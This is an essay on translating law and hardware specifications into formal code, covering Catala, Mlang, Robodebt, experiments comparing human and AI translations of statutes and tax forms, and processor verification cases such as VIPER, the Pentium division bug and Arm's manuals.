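A formal version of section 121 has to be more precise than the statute. For example, "two years" usually means 730 days, but 731 if the period includes a 29 February. Catala had no built-in year at the time, so the programmer had to give the duration in days. The group chose 730, relying on a Treasury regulation that treats a year as 365 days for this purpose. Someone reading only the statute could reasonably have counted calendar years, and a seller who moved out a day early could then have lost the whole exclusion.

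The statute also does not explicitly state whether the two years of ownership and the two years of use must be the same two years. Suppose a tenant lives in a house for two years, then buys it, moves out, and sells it two years later. The Catala version lists periods of ownership and periods of use separately and tests each list on its own, so this seller qualifies.

Date calculations can be ambiguous in many other laws. If a deadline falls one month after 31 January, it could be the last day of February or 1 March, because there is no 31 February. Catala originally used an existing software library that made such rounding choices automatically. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a replacement that lets programmers state the rounding rule wherever the law or an accepted interpretation provides one. For the remaining cases, the compiler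 can pass the date calculations to an analysis tool called Mopsa, which tries to determine whether the choice of rounding can change the outcome. The results can show lawyers where they need to decide which rounding is lawful.

### What the F* proof covers

The Catala compiler translates a program in stages. It first simplifies the surface syntax and puts the definitions in order. It then turns scopes into ordinary functions, which leaves a small language whose only unusual feature is the default expression. Next, it replaces default expressions with constructions that common programming languages have, and can then produce code in a language such as OCaml.

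Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F* to verify only the step that replaces default expressions. They showed that if a program in the small language evaluates to some value, its translation evaluates to the translation of that value. The proof runs to about 3,500 lines and took one person-month. While writing it, they discovered that a more standard theorem they had hoped to prove was false. That theorem required the translated program to follow the original step by step, but the translation delays evaluating each exception until it is needed. They instead proved that the two programs eventually converge.

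The proof does not cover some features of the language. The compiler that people run contains a separate version of this stage, about 100 lines long, which the group compared with the proved version by eye.

A compiler proof also does not stop a programmer from writing down the wrong rule. Merigoux and colleagues tested whether lawyers could catch such a mistake by showing 18 law students part of section 121 in Catala with one comparison sign reversed. After a short briefing and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of them had spotted the error, so five were willing to certify a wrong rule. The researchers still found the result encouraging, since the students had never programmed and did not know US tax law. Later researchers have run larger trials with human coders and AI models.

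### Errors in French benefit rules

The group also formalized the whole calculation of French family benefits, which parents receive based on how many dependent children they have. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The Catala version is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. Its results matched those of the government's online simulator on the test cases the group could try.

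The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the group read its source code, which is part of a public project called OpenFisca. They found that the program applied the income limit for these benefits to families with one child in France's overseas territories, whom the Code exempts. OpenFisca's developers corrected the mistake after the group reported it. Comparing results had not revealed the error, and the group found it only because they read the program just after working through every article.

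The faulty program produced estimates for the public. The benefits agency makes payments with a separate system called CRISTAL, so the finding does not show that any family received too little.

*Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux 2022) describes a larger project on housing benefits, in which 106 pages of law became a 7,000-line program. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours working together, and legal research and further programming took another 120 hours. This time the mistakes were in the law. An executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and omitted a table of figures that the calculation requires. The government corrected both errors in an order of 29 July 2022. A faithful translation of the earlier order would have used €459. The text of a law usually matches its intent, but here a programmer had to know which one to follow.

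### Mlang and the French income tax

Catala starts from the statute, whereas a related project by Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko started from a program that the French tax authority had been using for decades. The authority designed a language called M in 1990 to express the income-tax rules, and by 2018 the rules in M came to 92,000 lines. M was too limited for some calculations that involve several tax years, and nobody at the authority had the expertise to extend it. Staff instead added a program in C that runs the M rules repeatedly with different settings. This program grew to 35,000 lines. The authority published most of the M rules but kept the C program secret for fear of security problems, so outsiders could not reproduce a tax bill.

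In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020), Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko describe how they reconstructed the system. They first spent more than a year working out what M programs mean. When a taxpayer leaves a box on the form blank, for instance, M gives it an "undefined" value. Adding 0 to this value gives 0, but multiplying it by 5 gives undefined again. M also rounds positive numbers unusually, by adding 0.50005 and dropping the fraction, so 2.49996 becomes 3 instead of the usual 2.

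At first the group typed test cases into the authority's public tax simulator and adjusted their account of M until the results matched. Once this had earned them some credibility, the authority let them read the secret code in its offices, on condition that they took nothing away. They then wrote a new compiler, Mlang, and a small companion language to replace the C program. They also used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to prove that every well-formed program in the core of M produces either a value or an error. The proof rules out forgotten cases in their definition of the language, but it does not show whether the amounts are right.

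The group relied on tests to check the amounts. Lawyers at the tax authority write private test cases by hand each year, and Mlang gave the expected result in all 476 that the group could use for the 2018 rules. Since these cases covered a limited range of households, the group also generated new ones. It made 1,267 by randomly changing the existing cases, but most were too similar to the originals to exercise new parts of the rules. Fuzzing, in which software searches for inputs that make a program behave in new ways, produced about 30,000 valid cases, which the group reduced to 275. These covered much more of the tax code and exposed several bugs in Mlang. The authority did not share its tests for bills that it adjusts after an audit.

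By September 2022, Mlang had passed all the private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021, according to the project's own documentation, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*. The documentation warns that agreement with the tax authority's software shows that Mlang reproduces that software, so if the authority misread the law in 1995, Mlang reproduces the misreading. The authority's tests are somewhat better evidence than this suggests, because lawyers wrote them, but they check only the households the lawyers thought of.

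Comparisons between programs are common in this field. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) lists examples, including comparisons of the US tax models Tax-Calculator and PolicyEngine with a third, TAXSIM-35. If two such programs disagree, at least one is wrong or the law is unclear, but programs that agree may still share a mistake, especially if their developers relied on the same official guidance.

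### What was in use by 2026

In 2020 the tax authority formally approved Mlang as the replacement for its old compiler, and Merigoux and colleagues expected it to process every French income-tax return within a few years. The project archived its original public repository on 30 January 2026. The *Mlang* entry on code.gouv.fr, a French government index of open-source software, lists a repository under the tax authority's own account. The authority has therefore probably taken over the compiler, but this does not prove that it already uses Mlang to calculate tax bills.

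Catala appears to be further from routine use. Its documentation still describes it as a research project with an unstable compiler that lacks some features. *Experience report* explains that the housing-benefits program was an exercise in replicating CRISTAL, and there is no clear public evidence that any authority uses Catala code to pay benefits.

Replacing the existing systems would be an enormous task. Merigoux put the French benefits agency's software at 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a language from around 1960, and the unemployment agency's at 1.3 million lines of Java. The law they implement changes every year, so anyone rewriting these systems has to keep up with the changes.

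### Calculation rules and the facts they need

The programs described so far use rules to calculate an amount from given facts. The Catala version of section 121 takes the gain, the date of sale, the type of tax return, any other recent sale, and the periods in which each person owned the home and used it as a principal residence. It adds up the periods, compares the total with 730 days and applies the right limit. It does not determine whether a particular house was someone's principal residence.

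It can be hard to determine which of a person's homes is the principal residence. Suppose a single woman owns a flat in the city, where she works four days a week, and a house by the sea, where her children go to school. She sells the house for a gain of $300,000. If the house was her principal residence, $50,000 of the gain is taxable. If the flat was, all of it is taxable. US tax regulations give weight to where the owner spends most of the year, but also list other factors, including the owner's place of work, where the family lives, and the address on tax returns and the driving licence. The program would calculate the taxable gain correctly whichever home was entered as the principal residence.

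A programmer could define the principal residence as the home where the owner spent the most nights. As with a precise definition of "vehicle" in Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, the result would sometimes differ from that of a court that had considered all the circumstances. Unlike a legislature, a programmer has no authority to make the definition binding.

One of the main objections in COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an assessment by a research project on law and computing, is that people who write law as code have to interpret it but usually lack a judge's power to settle what it means. Users may still take their output as the legal position. The assessment also disputes the Catala project's stated aim of "semantic equivalence" with the law, because a statute's meaning depends partly on court decisions and fundamental rights, which are found in other documents and can change while the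 statute's text stays the same. This second objection is less serious for the length of a year in section 121, which a regulation specifies, than for a term such as "principal residence".

Lawyers, officials and courts interpret a legal rule when they apply it to a case, and the people affected can dispute their interpretation. Diver argues in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that a program which carries out its own result can change someone's position before anyone has considered whether the rule fits. Diver accepts that some such software could strengthen legal protection.

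Catala's developers largely accept that it suits only some areas of law. They designed it for areas with well-defined categories where officials rarely need to use judgement. Its manual urges caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits, though automating benefits can also go badly wrong.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover money from people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. Australian law bases many benefits on a person's income in each fortnight. The scheme took the tax office's figure for a person's annual income, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. It then demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment unless the person could disprove it, often with payslips that were several years old.

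Let yₜ be someone's income in fortnight t, Y the total for the year, and b(y) the benefit due in a fortnight with income y. For the fortnights in which the person claimed, the law and the scheme calculated different totals:

Law: Σ b(yₜ)

Robodebt: Σ b(Y/26)

Average and actual fortnightly income give the same benefit if income is the same in every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their income has changed. Suppose, with invented rates, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and claims for the other 13 fortnights with no income. He is entitled to 13 × $500 = $6,500. His annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, for which the benefit is only $50. The scheme would have calculated his entitlement as 13 × $50 = $650 and demanded the remaining $5,850,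 although he had reported his income correctly and owed nothing.

The fault lay in the averaging rule, which did not match the law, rather than in the arithmetic. A programmer could have written the rule as a formal specification and proved that the software followed it for every recipient without detecting this error.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was invalid, and in 2020 it announced refunds. The court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, and the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In addition to the refunds, the government paid A$112 million in compensation under the settlement, including legal costs.

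In July 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its findings suggest that a better programming language alone would not have prevented it. Code written directly beneath the provision on fortnightly income would have made the mismatch easy to see, but some officials already knew about it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation, but the proposal sent to ministers in 2015 indicated that no change in the law was needed. In September 2025, after victims brought a further claim based on evidence from the commission, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

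## Experiments in which people and AI models translate law into logic

Mlang and the Catala programs each contain one team's reading of the law. To learn how much a translation depends on who writes it, several research groups have given the same text to different people or AI models and compared the results.

### Counting speeding offences

Programmers can automate the same speed limit very differently, even though the task seems to require only comparing two numbers. Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson studied this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which two of them presented in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). They gave 52 programmers the speeds recorded by a sensor in a car during an hour-long commute, and each programmer worked alone to write a program that issued mock tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish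 liability?*, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

A driver is speeding at time t if v(t) > L, where v(t) is the driver's speed and L is the limit. But this formula does not determine how many offences the driver commits. Suppose the limit is 60 miles per hour and the readings are 59, 61, 62, 60, 58, 61 and 59. A program that penalizes every reading above the limit issues three tickets. If it treats consecutive readings above the limit as one offence, it issues two. If it allows a margin of a few miles per hour, as police usually do, it issues none. The margin matters because the test car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. Lawmakers had little reason to specify how to count offences while officers took occasional readings by hand.

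The range of results probably overstates how differently people read the law, because some of the variation may come from the instructions the programmers received. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers worked in separate groups, and the researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law.

### Three coders and the Australian Copyright Act

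In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had three legally trained research assistants translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act 1968 into Turnip, a language that uses defeasible deontic logic. This logic lets exceptions override general rules, as Catala does, and has symbols for obligations and permissions. The assistants had up to 7.5 hours a week for two weeks. In the first week they worked separately on four exceptions to copyright, such as fair dealing for research or study. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on names for key terms, and then separately translated three other sections.

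Witt and colleagues measured similarity by dividing the number of items two coders had in common by the average number the two had written. If one coder defined 40 terms and another 60, and 10 were the same, the similarity would be 20%. The average similarity of terms across the three pairs of coders rose from 4.27% in the first week to 57.64% in the second. The average similarity of complete rules rose only from 0% to 1.01%.

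Part of the rise in terms was automatic, since the coders had just written a common list. The sections also differed between the weeks, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from the meeting rather than the text.

The figures for rules understate how much the coders agreed, because the software compared the wording of the code. The Act gives the owner of copyright in certain works, other than computer programs, the exclusive right to rent them out in a sound recording. One coder wrote a single rule with the condition "not a computer program". Another wrote a general rule, a second rule denying the right for computer programs, and a statement that the second takes priority. Both versions exclude computer programs from the right, but the software found no match. The coders also divided the text differently. For the research exception, one defined a single term for "research or study"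 and another defined eight narrower terms.

When the researchers tidied the code by hand, mostly by standardizing names and tenses, the similarity of rules rose to 16.85% in the first week and 38.72% in the second. Some of the remaining differences were about law rather than style. The coders found vague words, ambiguous grammar and lists that might be incomplete, and some questions depended on the facts of future cases.

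In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025) tried to make coders more consistent by giving them a fixed method. Coders break each sentence into parts such as subject, predicate and object, and build term names from these parts. Eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned the method and used it on the same Act. They translated three sections while the researchers monitored them, then five others independently.

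| Study and stage | Terms alike | Rules alike | Terms alike after manual work | Rules alike after manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues, week one | 4.27% | 0% | 39.62% | 16.85% |
| Witt and colleagues, week two | 57.64% | 1.01% | 84.86% | 38.72% |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues, monitored | 88.9% | 86.7% | 97.53% | 97.33% |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues, independent | 46.83% | 18.05% | 58.22% | 37.5% |

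In the follow-up study, the manual work consisted of matching terms and rules that had the same meaning but different wording. Monitoring may explain much of the very high similarity in the monitored work. The fairest comparison is between Witt's first week and the independent stage in Dhaka, which cover nearly the same sections. After manual work, the similarity of rules was 16.85% in Witt's first week and 37.5% in Dhaka. The method may well have helped, but the Dhaka figure comes from a single pair of groups, who had already practised on other sections. Even after training, the two groups agreed on well under half of the rules when they worked without monitoring.

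### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

Similar wording is only a rough guide to whether two programs would decide a case the same way. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues examined the programs' decisions. They asked 15 teams to build a web tool that advises people on whether bankruptcy will cancel their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had professional legal experience.

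The teams worked from an excerpt of section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code. It lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, domestic support such as alimony, and certain debts for education. An education debt does not survive if repaying it would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. For each debt d,

survives(d) ⇔ fraud(d) ∨ support(d) ∨ (education(d) ∧ ¬hardship(d))

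Courts all agree that each debt must be considered separately. Someone who owes medical bills and child support can be free of the medical bills and still owe the child support. Likewise, in the formula, a student loan has no effect on whether a different debt survives. Several teams nevertheless concluded that people who had committed fraud could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One pair of programmers said this did not seem right but decided it was what the text meant.

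The meaning of "undue hardship" is less certain. Most federal appeals courts require debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in two regional circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. A faithful tool would therefore need to account for where the user lives, and a judge would still have to decide whether the user's situation meets the test.

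Escher and colleagues tested each tool on invented debtors with several kinds of debt. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, even when a team included a legal expert. The participants did not recognize the errors. The computer scientists spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 for the law students, and tended to treat the words of the statute as sufficient. Some copied definitions from websites about other areas of law.

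Catala's developers recommend that a lawyer and a programmer write code together, and this experiment suggests that putting the two in one team is not enough. It did not test their method, though, because the teams used JavaScript, which has no special support for legal rules, and spent an average of about three hours on the whole exercise, including a warm-up task. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to legal hackathons and small non-profit projects, and caution against applying the results to companies that refine their software over many years.

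### Finding where two readings disagree

AI models can quickly and cheaply produce many translations of a law into a formal language. Researchers call this kind of translation from ordinary language autoformalization. The resulting code may run and still be wrong. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wiles gave GPT-4 four legal statements to translate. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but contained the wrong rule, and two of those placed an obligation on the wrong people. This test only illustrates the problem, because it used just four statements and a model from 2023. People using current models also need a way to find such mistakes without reading every line.

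One approach is to write two readings of a law as logical conditions and have a solver search for cases where they give different results. A solver is software that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or establishes that there are none. Sarah Lawsky used this approach on section 121 of the US tax code, with the partial exclusion for people who have to move for work as her example.

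*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes the case of a man who has owned and lived in a house since 1996. He marries in January 1999, his wife moves in, and a year later he sells the house because her workplace has changed. The statute reduces the dollar limit for individuals or the one for couples, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't make clear which applies here. If each spouse's limit is calculated separately, the husband gets the full $250,000 and the wife gets half of that because she has lived there for one of the required two years, for a total of $375,000. On the other reading, the couple gets $500,000. A Treasury regulation has since adopted the first approach.

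Lawsky had the solver search for cases in which the two readings give different results, varying the periods of ownership and use, earlier exclusions and the gain. Yadamsuren and colleagues later built a similar detector in Prolog with help from GPT-5. Both programs contain the two competing readings, so someone must already have noticed the ambiguity. Several translators working independently can produce competing readings without anyone knowing in advance where the ambiguity lies.

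### Nine AI models and ten EU provisions

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine AI models formalize ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the General Data Protection Regulation, the AI Act and consumer law. They explain their method with an invented rule about keeping personal data. An organization may keep data if it has a legal basis for doing so and no ground for deletion applies. It has to delete the data if

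(a) the retention period has expired;

(b) the person has requested erasure.

The rule deliberately omits "and" or "or" between (a) and (b). Write b for "there is a legal basis", p for "the period has expired" and e for "the person has requested erasure". Two translators might write

A: keep ⇔ b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)

B: keep ⇔ b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

Without a legal basis, neither version allows the organization to keep the data. With one, the results are as follows.

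| Period expired | Erasure requested | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | Delete | Keep |
| No | Yes | Delete | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |

The versions disagree when there is a legal basis and exactly one ground for deletion applies. In Vernie and Grabmair's illustration, a hospital has treatment records whose retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. The hospital may not keep the records under version A but may keep them under version B.

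Three yes-or-no facts give only eight combinations, which anyone can check by hand. Real provisions have far too many, so a solver does the work:

1. It finds one combination of facts for which the two versions give different answers.
2. It removes every fact that is not needed to force the disagreement. What remains is a pattern such as "legal basis, period expired, no request".
3. It excludes all cases that fit this pattern and looks for another disagreement.
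4. It stops when there are none left.

The resulting list covers every case on which the versions disagree. Some pairs of versions differed in a single pattern, and one pair differed in 58,283 patterns.

The two versions need the same variables before the solver can start. One version may treat an erasure request as a single fact, while another has a separate variable for each way of making one. Vernie and Grabmair had Claude Opus 4.6 match the concepts in different versions, then compared the versions at the most detailed level they shared. Opus 4.6 was the only one of three candidate models to give consistent matches in repeated runs. Consistent matches can still be wrong, but in manual inspections they found the matches mostly accurate.

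The nine models produced 90 formalizations, which form 360 pairs. In 304 pairs, the versions had enough in common for a useful comparison. Roughly half of these pairs were logically equivalent, and the rest gave different results in at least one case. Pairs with similar structure were no more likely to be equivalent. Among the quarter with the most structure in common, only 42% were. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other model in 71% of its pairs and Qwen 3.5 in 32%, but these rates do not measure quality, since a model that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that is right.

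One of the disagreements concerned Article 5 of the AI Act. It bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial geometry, to infer an individual's race and certain other characteristics. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets", or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The test case was a system that infers race from faces, which a company sells to police forces and which nobody uses to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 wrote versions that prohibit it. The versions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allow it. (The ninth model's version lacked the part of the structure where the others diverged.)

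With E for "law-enforcement use" and D for "lawfully acquired data", the two groups treated police systems as exempt under different conditions:

E

E ∧ D

Layman Allen described this kind of ambiguity in 1957. People disagree about the exception too. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, but civil-society groups have argued that the wording supports a narrower reading. Vernie and Grabmair take no position.

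Other disagreements come from mistakes. EU consumer law can treat a contract term as unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. In one test case, during the sign-up meeting, a gym manager made up a clause limiting the gym's liability. The customer could not influence the clause, and the gym cannot prove that she negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's version treats a term as not negotiated only if the business drafted it in advance and cannot prove negotiation, so it does not find this clause unfair. In the versions by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, either condition is enough. Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi's version wrong because the rule about proof is a safeguard for consumers, not a further requirement.

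Kimi and GLM also made the same mistake. Both treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, although the directive gives it only as one case in which a term always counts as non-negotiated. Comparing the two versions cannot reveal this error. A lawyer can use disagreements to find where translators made different choices, but agreement does not show that a reading is right, just as it does not for tax programs that give the same result. Shared mistakes are a particular risk with AI models that learned from much of the same material.

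The models in this experiment saw only the text of each provision. A lawyer would also have consulted definitions elsewhere in the law, official guidelines and court decisions, so some of the disagreements might have disappeared with more context.

### US tax forms in Lean

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, obtained much better results with 26 US federal and state tax forms. The motive is partly cost. The US tax agency's free filing system, Direct File, took more than two years and $16 million to build. Han and colleagues used AI models to write the calculations in Lean, which can run programs as well as check proofs. The complete program has more than 10,000 lines. Their method has five steps:

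1. Software finds every box on a form and creates an empty function for each one that the taxpayer has to calculate.
2. An AI model fills in these functions by following the official instructions.
3. The program runs on example returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and the system compares the value in each box with the expected one.
4. The model rewrites any function that gave a wrong value, for up to 20 rounds.
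5. The researchers stop all changes and test the program on returns that accountants wrote separately and that played no part in the repairs.

They compared this with three alternatives. In the first, the model worked out the tax directly, without writing a program. In the second, it wrote a program but didn't repair it. In the third, it debugged the whole program from its test results, without the system identifying a faulty box. The table gives the percentage of returns for 2025 with every box correct.

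| Model | No program | No program, with web search | Unrepaired program | Whole-program repair | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
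| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not reported | not reported | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | not reported | not reported | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best model without a program got 66% of tax returns right, and the best repaired programs got all of them right. Most of GPT-6's gain came from writing a program, since its first attempt scored 95% before any repair. Box-by-box repair helped GPT-5.5 greatly, but three other models did better when they debugged the whole program. The paper reports 51 returns, but the percentages are consistent with 50 for the models without a program and 40 for the programs, so the two kinds of score may not come from exactly the same returns.

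Errors in a long calculation can spread. After box-by-box repair, GPT-5.5's program got 91.4% of boxes right on tax returns for 2024, but only 35.3% of returns were entirely correct. The main cause was one faulty line in the refund calculation, which made the return wrong for everyone who was due a refund.

### Why correct returns do not prove a program correct

Let f be the generated program and g a correct one. Testing on 40 returns establishes

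f(x₁) = g(x₁), …, f(x₄₀) = g(x₄₀)

whereas the programs are equivalent only if

∀x. f(x) = g(x)

A program can pass its tests and still get the deduction for state and local taxes wrong. For most filers in 2025, the deduction has a cap of $40,000, which falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. At an income of $550,000, the cap is $40,000 − 0.3 × $50,000 = $25,000. A program that always used $40,000 would overstate this cap by $15,000, but it would pass if the test set included nobody with an income above $500,000.

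The accountants' returns covered about 73% of the branches (the alternative paths a calculation can take) in the tax programs, and the returns used for repairs covered only 44%. A mistake in an untested branch would not have affected the scores. Even if the test returns were a random sample of real ones, getting all 40 right would rule out only error rates above about 7%, with 95% confidence.

Because the programs are in Lean, Han and colleagues could prove facts about them as well as test them. They had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, compare Claude Opus 5.5's functions for a random sample of 50 boxes with reference versions. Claude Code proved that 43 of the functions match their reference versions for every possible input. For the other seven, it found inputs on which the two versions gave different values.

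Six of the seven were mistakes by Opus. In one, the function looked for the label "SpouseDOB" when the input file had "SpouseDOB:" with a colon, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older. A couple in Virginia could lose an exemption as a result. In the seventh, Opus was right and the reference was wrong. The reference gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. A proof of equivalence covers all the inputs that tests miss, but it shows only that a program matches the reference, whose writers may have misread the instructions.

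### Why forms are easier than statutes

Officials do much of the work of interpretation before a rule reaches a tax form. They decide what the statute means, put the steps in order, and write instructions that ordinary taxpayers can follow. The tax agency's guide to selling a home, for example, adds up the two spouses' limits, so someone who formalizes the guide doesn't have to interpret the statute's words "whichever is applicable". Taxpayers also supply some of the harder facts, such as whether they count as married. The agency updates its forms and instructions every year, while changes to a statute may be spread over many amendments and cross-references.

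Forms also make mistakes easier to locate. A worked return gives the expected value for each box, so a wrong value points to the function that produced it. A statute has no intermediate answers like these. Vernie and Grabmair, by contrast, chose provisions with nested conditions that would force the models to interpret them.

But a form has less legal authority than the statute behind it. Like Mlang, a program that follows the form perfectly will reproduce any mistake the tax agency made in interpreting the statute.

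Some of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the models, since GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and might avoid errors like the one about the gym contract. But a better model cannot find a settled meaning for the exception in Article 5 while regulators and civil-society groups still disagree about it. It could set out both readings and the cases in which they differ, and leave the choice to a court.

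## Processor specifications compared with real chips

Engineers who formalize a processor can settle many questions that stay open in law. Designers start from an instruction set architecture (ISA), which defines what each instruction does as seen by software, and build the chip to follow it. Anyone can check a formal version of the ISA by running the same instructions on it and on the chip and comparing the results, or by asking the people who wrote the ISA. These checks also matter for software, because a proof about running software relies on a domain assumption about how the processor behaves.

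### The VIPER dispute

In the 1980s the British Ministry of Defence feared that computer errors would cost lives. Its research station at Malvern designed VIPER, a simple 32-bit microprocessor that halted whenever it detected an error such as an illegal instruction. According to an advertisement, VIPER was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

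Brock and Hunt reviewed that claim for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991). The designers had described VIPER at several levels, from a function that gives the effect of one instruction down to individual logic gates. A full proof would have to connect the highest level to the lowest.

| Connection | State of the proof |
|---|---|
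| Effect of an instruction to its phases (fetch, execute and so on) | Complete, but with no link to the rest |
| Effect of an instruction to the main blocks of the chip | Unfinished |
| Main blocks to gates | Simulation with chosen test patterns |

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University produced the complete proof with the proof assistant HOL. It took six months and more than a million elementary inferences. A Malvern scientist had earlier proved the same thing by hand, but Cohn found that the description of the phases was wrong. For example, it had the processor check the legality of the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. The real chips did not have this fault, because the designers had written that description only for the proof.

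Brock and Hunt admired the VIPER project but concluded that claims of formal verification were "unfounded". They also found that the top-level specification left out important behaviour. The processor was supposed to halt if its memory took too long to respond, but the specification did not represent time.

Even VIPER's specification of addition was incomplete. Computers usually store signed integers in a code called two's complement. In a four-bit version, 0101 stands for 5 and 0100 for 4, but adding them gives 1001, which stands for −7. VIPER was supposed to stop when a sum overflowed in this way. To rely on this, a programmer needs to prove that whenever the overflow signal is off, the result stands for the true sum. The specification described addition only as an operation on bits, without defining which signed integer the bits stood for, so a programmer could not state this property.

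In a foreword to the review, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, accepted that the proof was incomplete. He added that nobody can strictly claim a "proof" of any physical device, citing Fetzer's 1988 argument about causal systems. That objection would have remained even if Cohn had filled every gap. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote about the controversy in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991), and later distinguished two conceptions of proof, formal proof and rigorous argument, in *Proof and the computer* (1996). VIPER's mixture of proof, simulation and informal reasoning might count as a rigorous argument, but it was not a formal proof.

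Charter Technologies, which had sold VIPER products, sued the Ministry over its claims. In May 1991 a defence minister told Parliament that nobody had found an error in the design and that the Ministry did not use VIPER in any safety-critical system (Hansard, 1991). Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on what "proved" meant.

### The Pentium division bug

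In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The best-known example is

4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.33382…

for which the Pentium gave 1.33374. The chip performed something like long division in base 4. At each step it looked up the next digit of the answer, from −2 to 2, in a table. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Later steps could not repair the damage, because all the later digits together can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3 of a unit in the current place.

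Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so a billion random tests would have had about a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Chip replacement and related costs came to $475 million.

A 1985 international standard left no doubt about the correct result of a division, which is the exact quotient rounded to a number the machine can represent. This made division well suited to proof, and the cost of the bug gave companies a strong reason to try. In 1995 J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved the division algorithm of AMD's K5 processor correct. Intel built up its own verification teams and used formal verification as the main way to check the part of its late-2000s Core i7 processors that executes instructions.

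### Turning Arm's manual into a program

A complete ISA is much harder to specify than division. Arm designs the processors in most mobile phones and in many small devices. Its manuals for two main families ran to over 6,000 pages and included more than 50,000 lines of pseudocode, which resembles a program but is meant for human readers. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to make this material executable.

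The initial clean-up changed about 12% of the lines, mostly to correct slips that would cause problems for a computer but confuse few human readers. The manuals also had gaps, such as describing the basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving to the next one only in scattered English passages. Writing that cycle as code meant deciding, for instance, what happens if the fetch fails.

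Arm already had thousands of programs for testing new chips, and Reid ran them on the specification. The programs for 64-bit application processors numbered over 11,000 and executed more than 2.5 billion instructions. The specification passed all the tests of ordinary instructions. In tests of features that operating systems use, the microcontroller version passed everything, while the application version passed 98% to 100%, depending on the feature. These figures exclude debugging and multiprocessor tests, which made up just under half of the total.

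A failed test did not always mean that the specification was wrong. In one case the English text and the pseudocode disagreed. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's simulator followed the English, and somebody had changed the test to match the simulator. The architects said the pseudocode was right, so Arm corrected the text, the test and the simulator.

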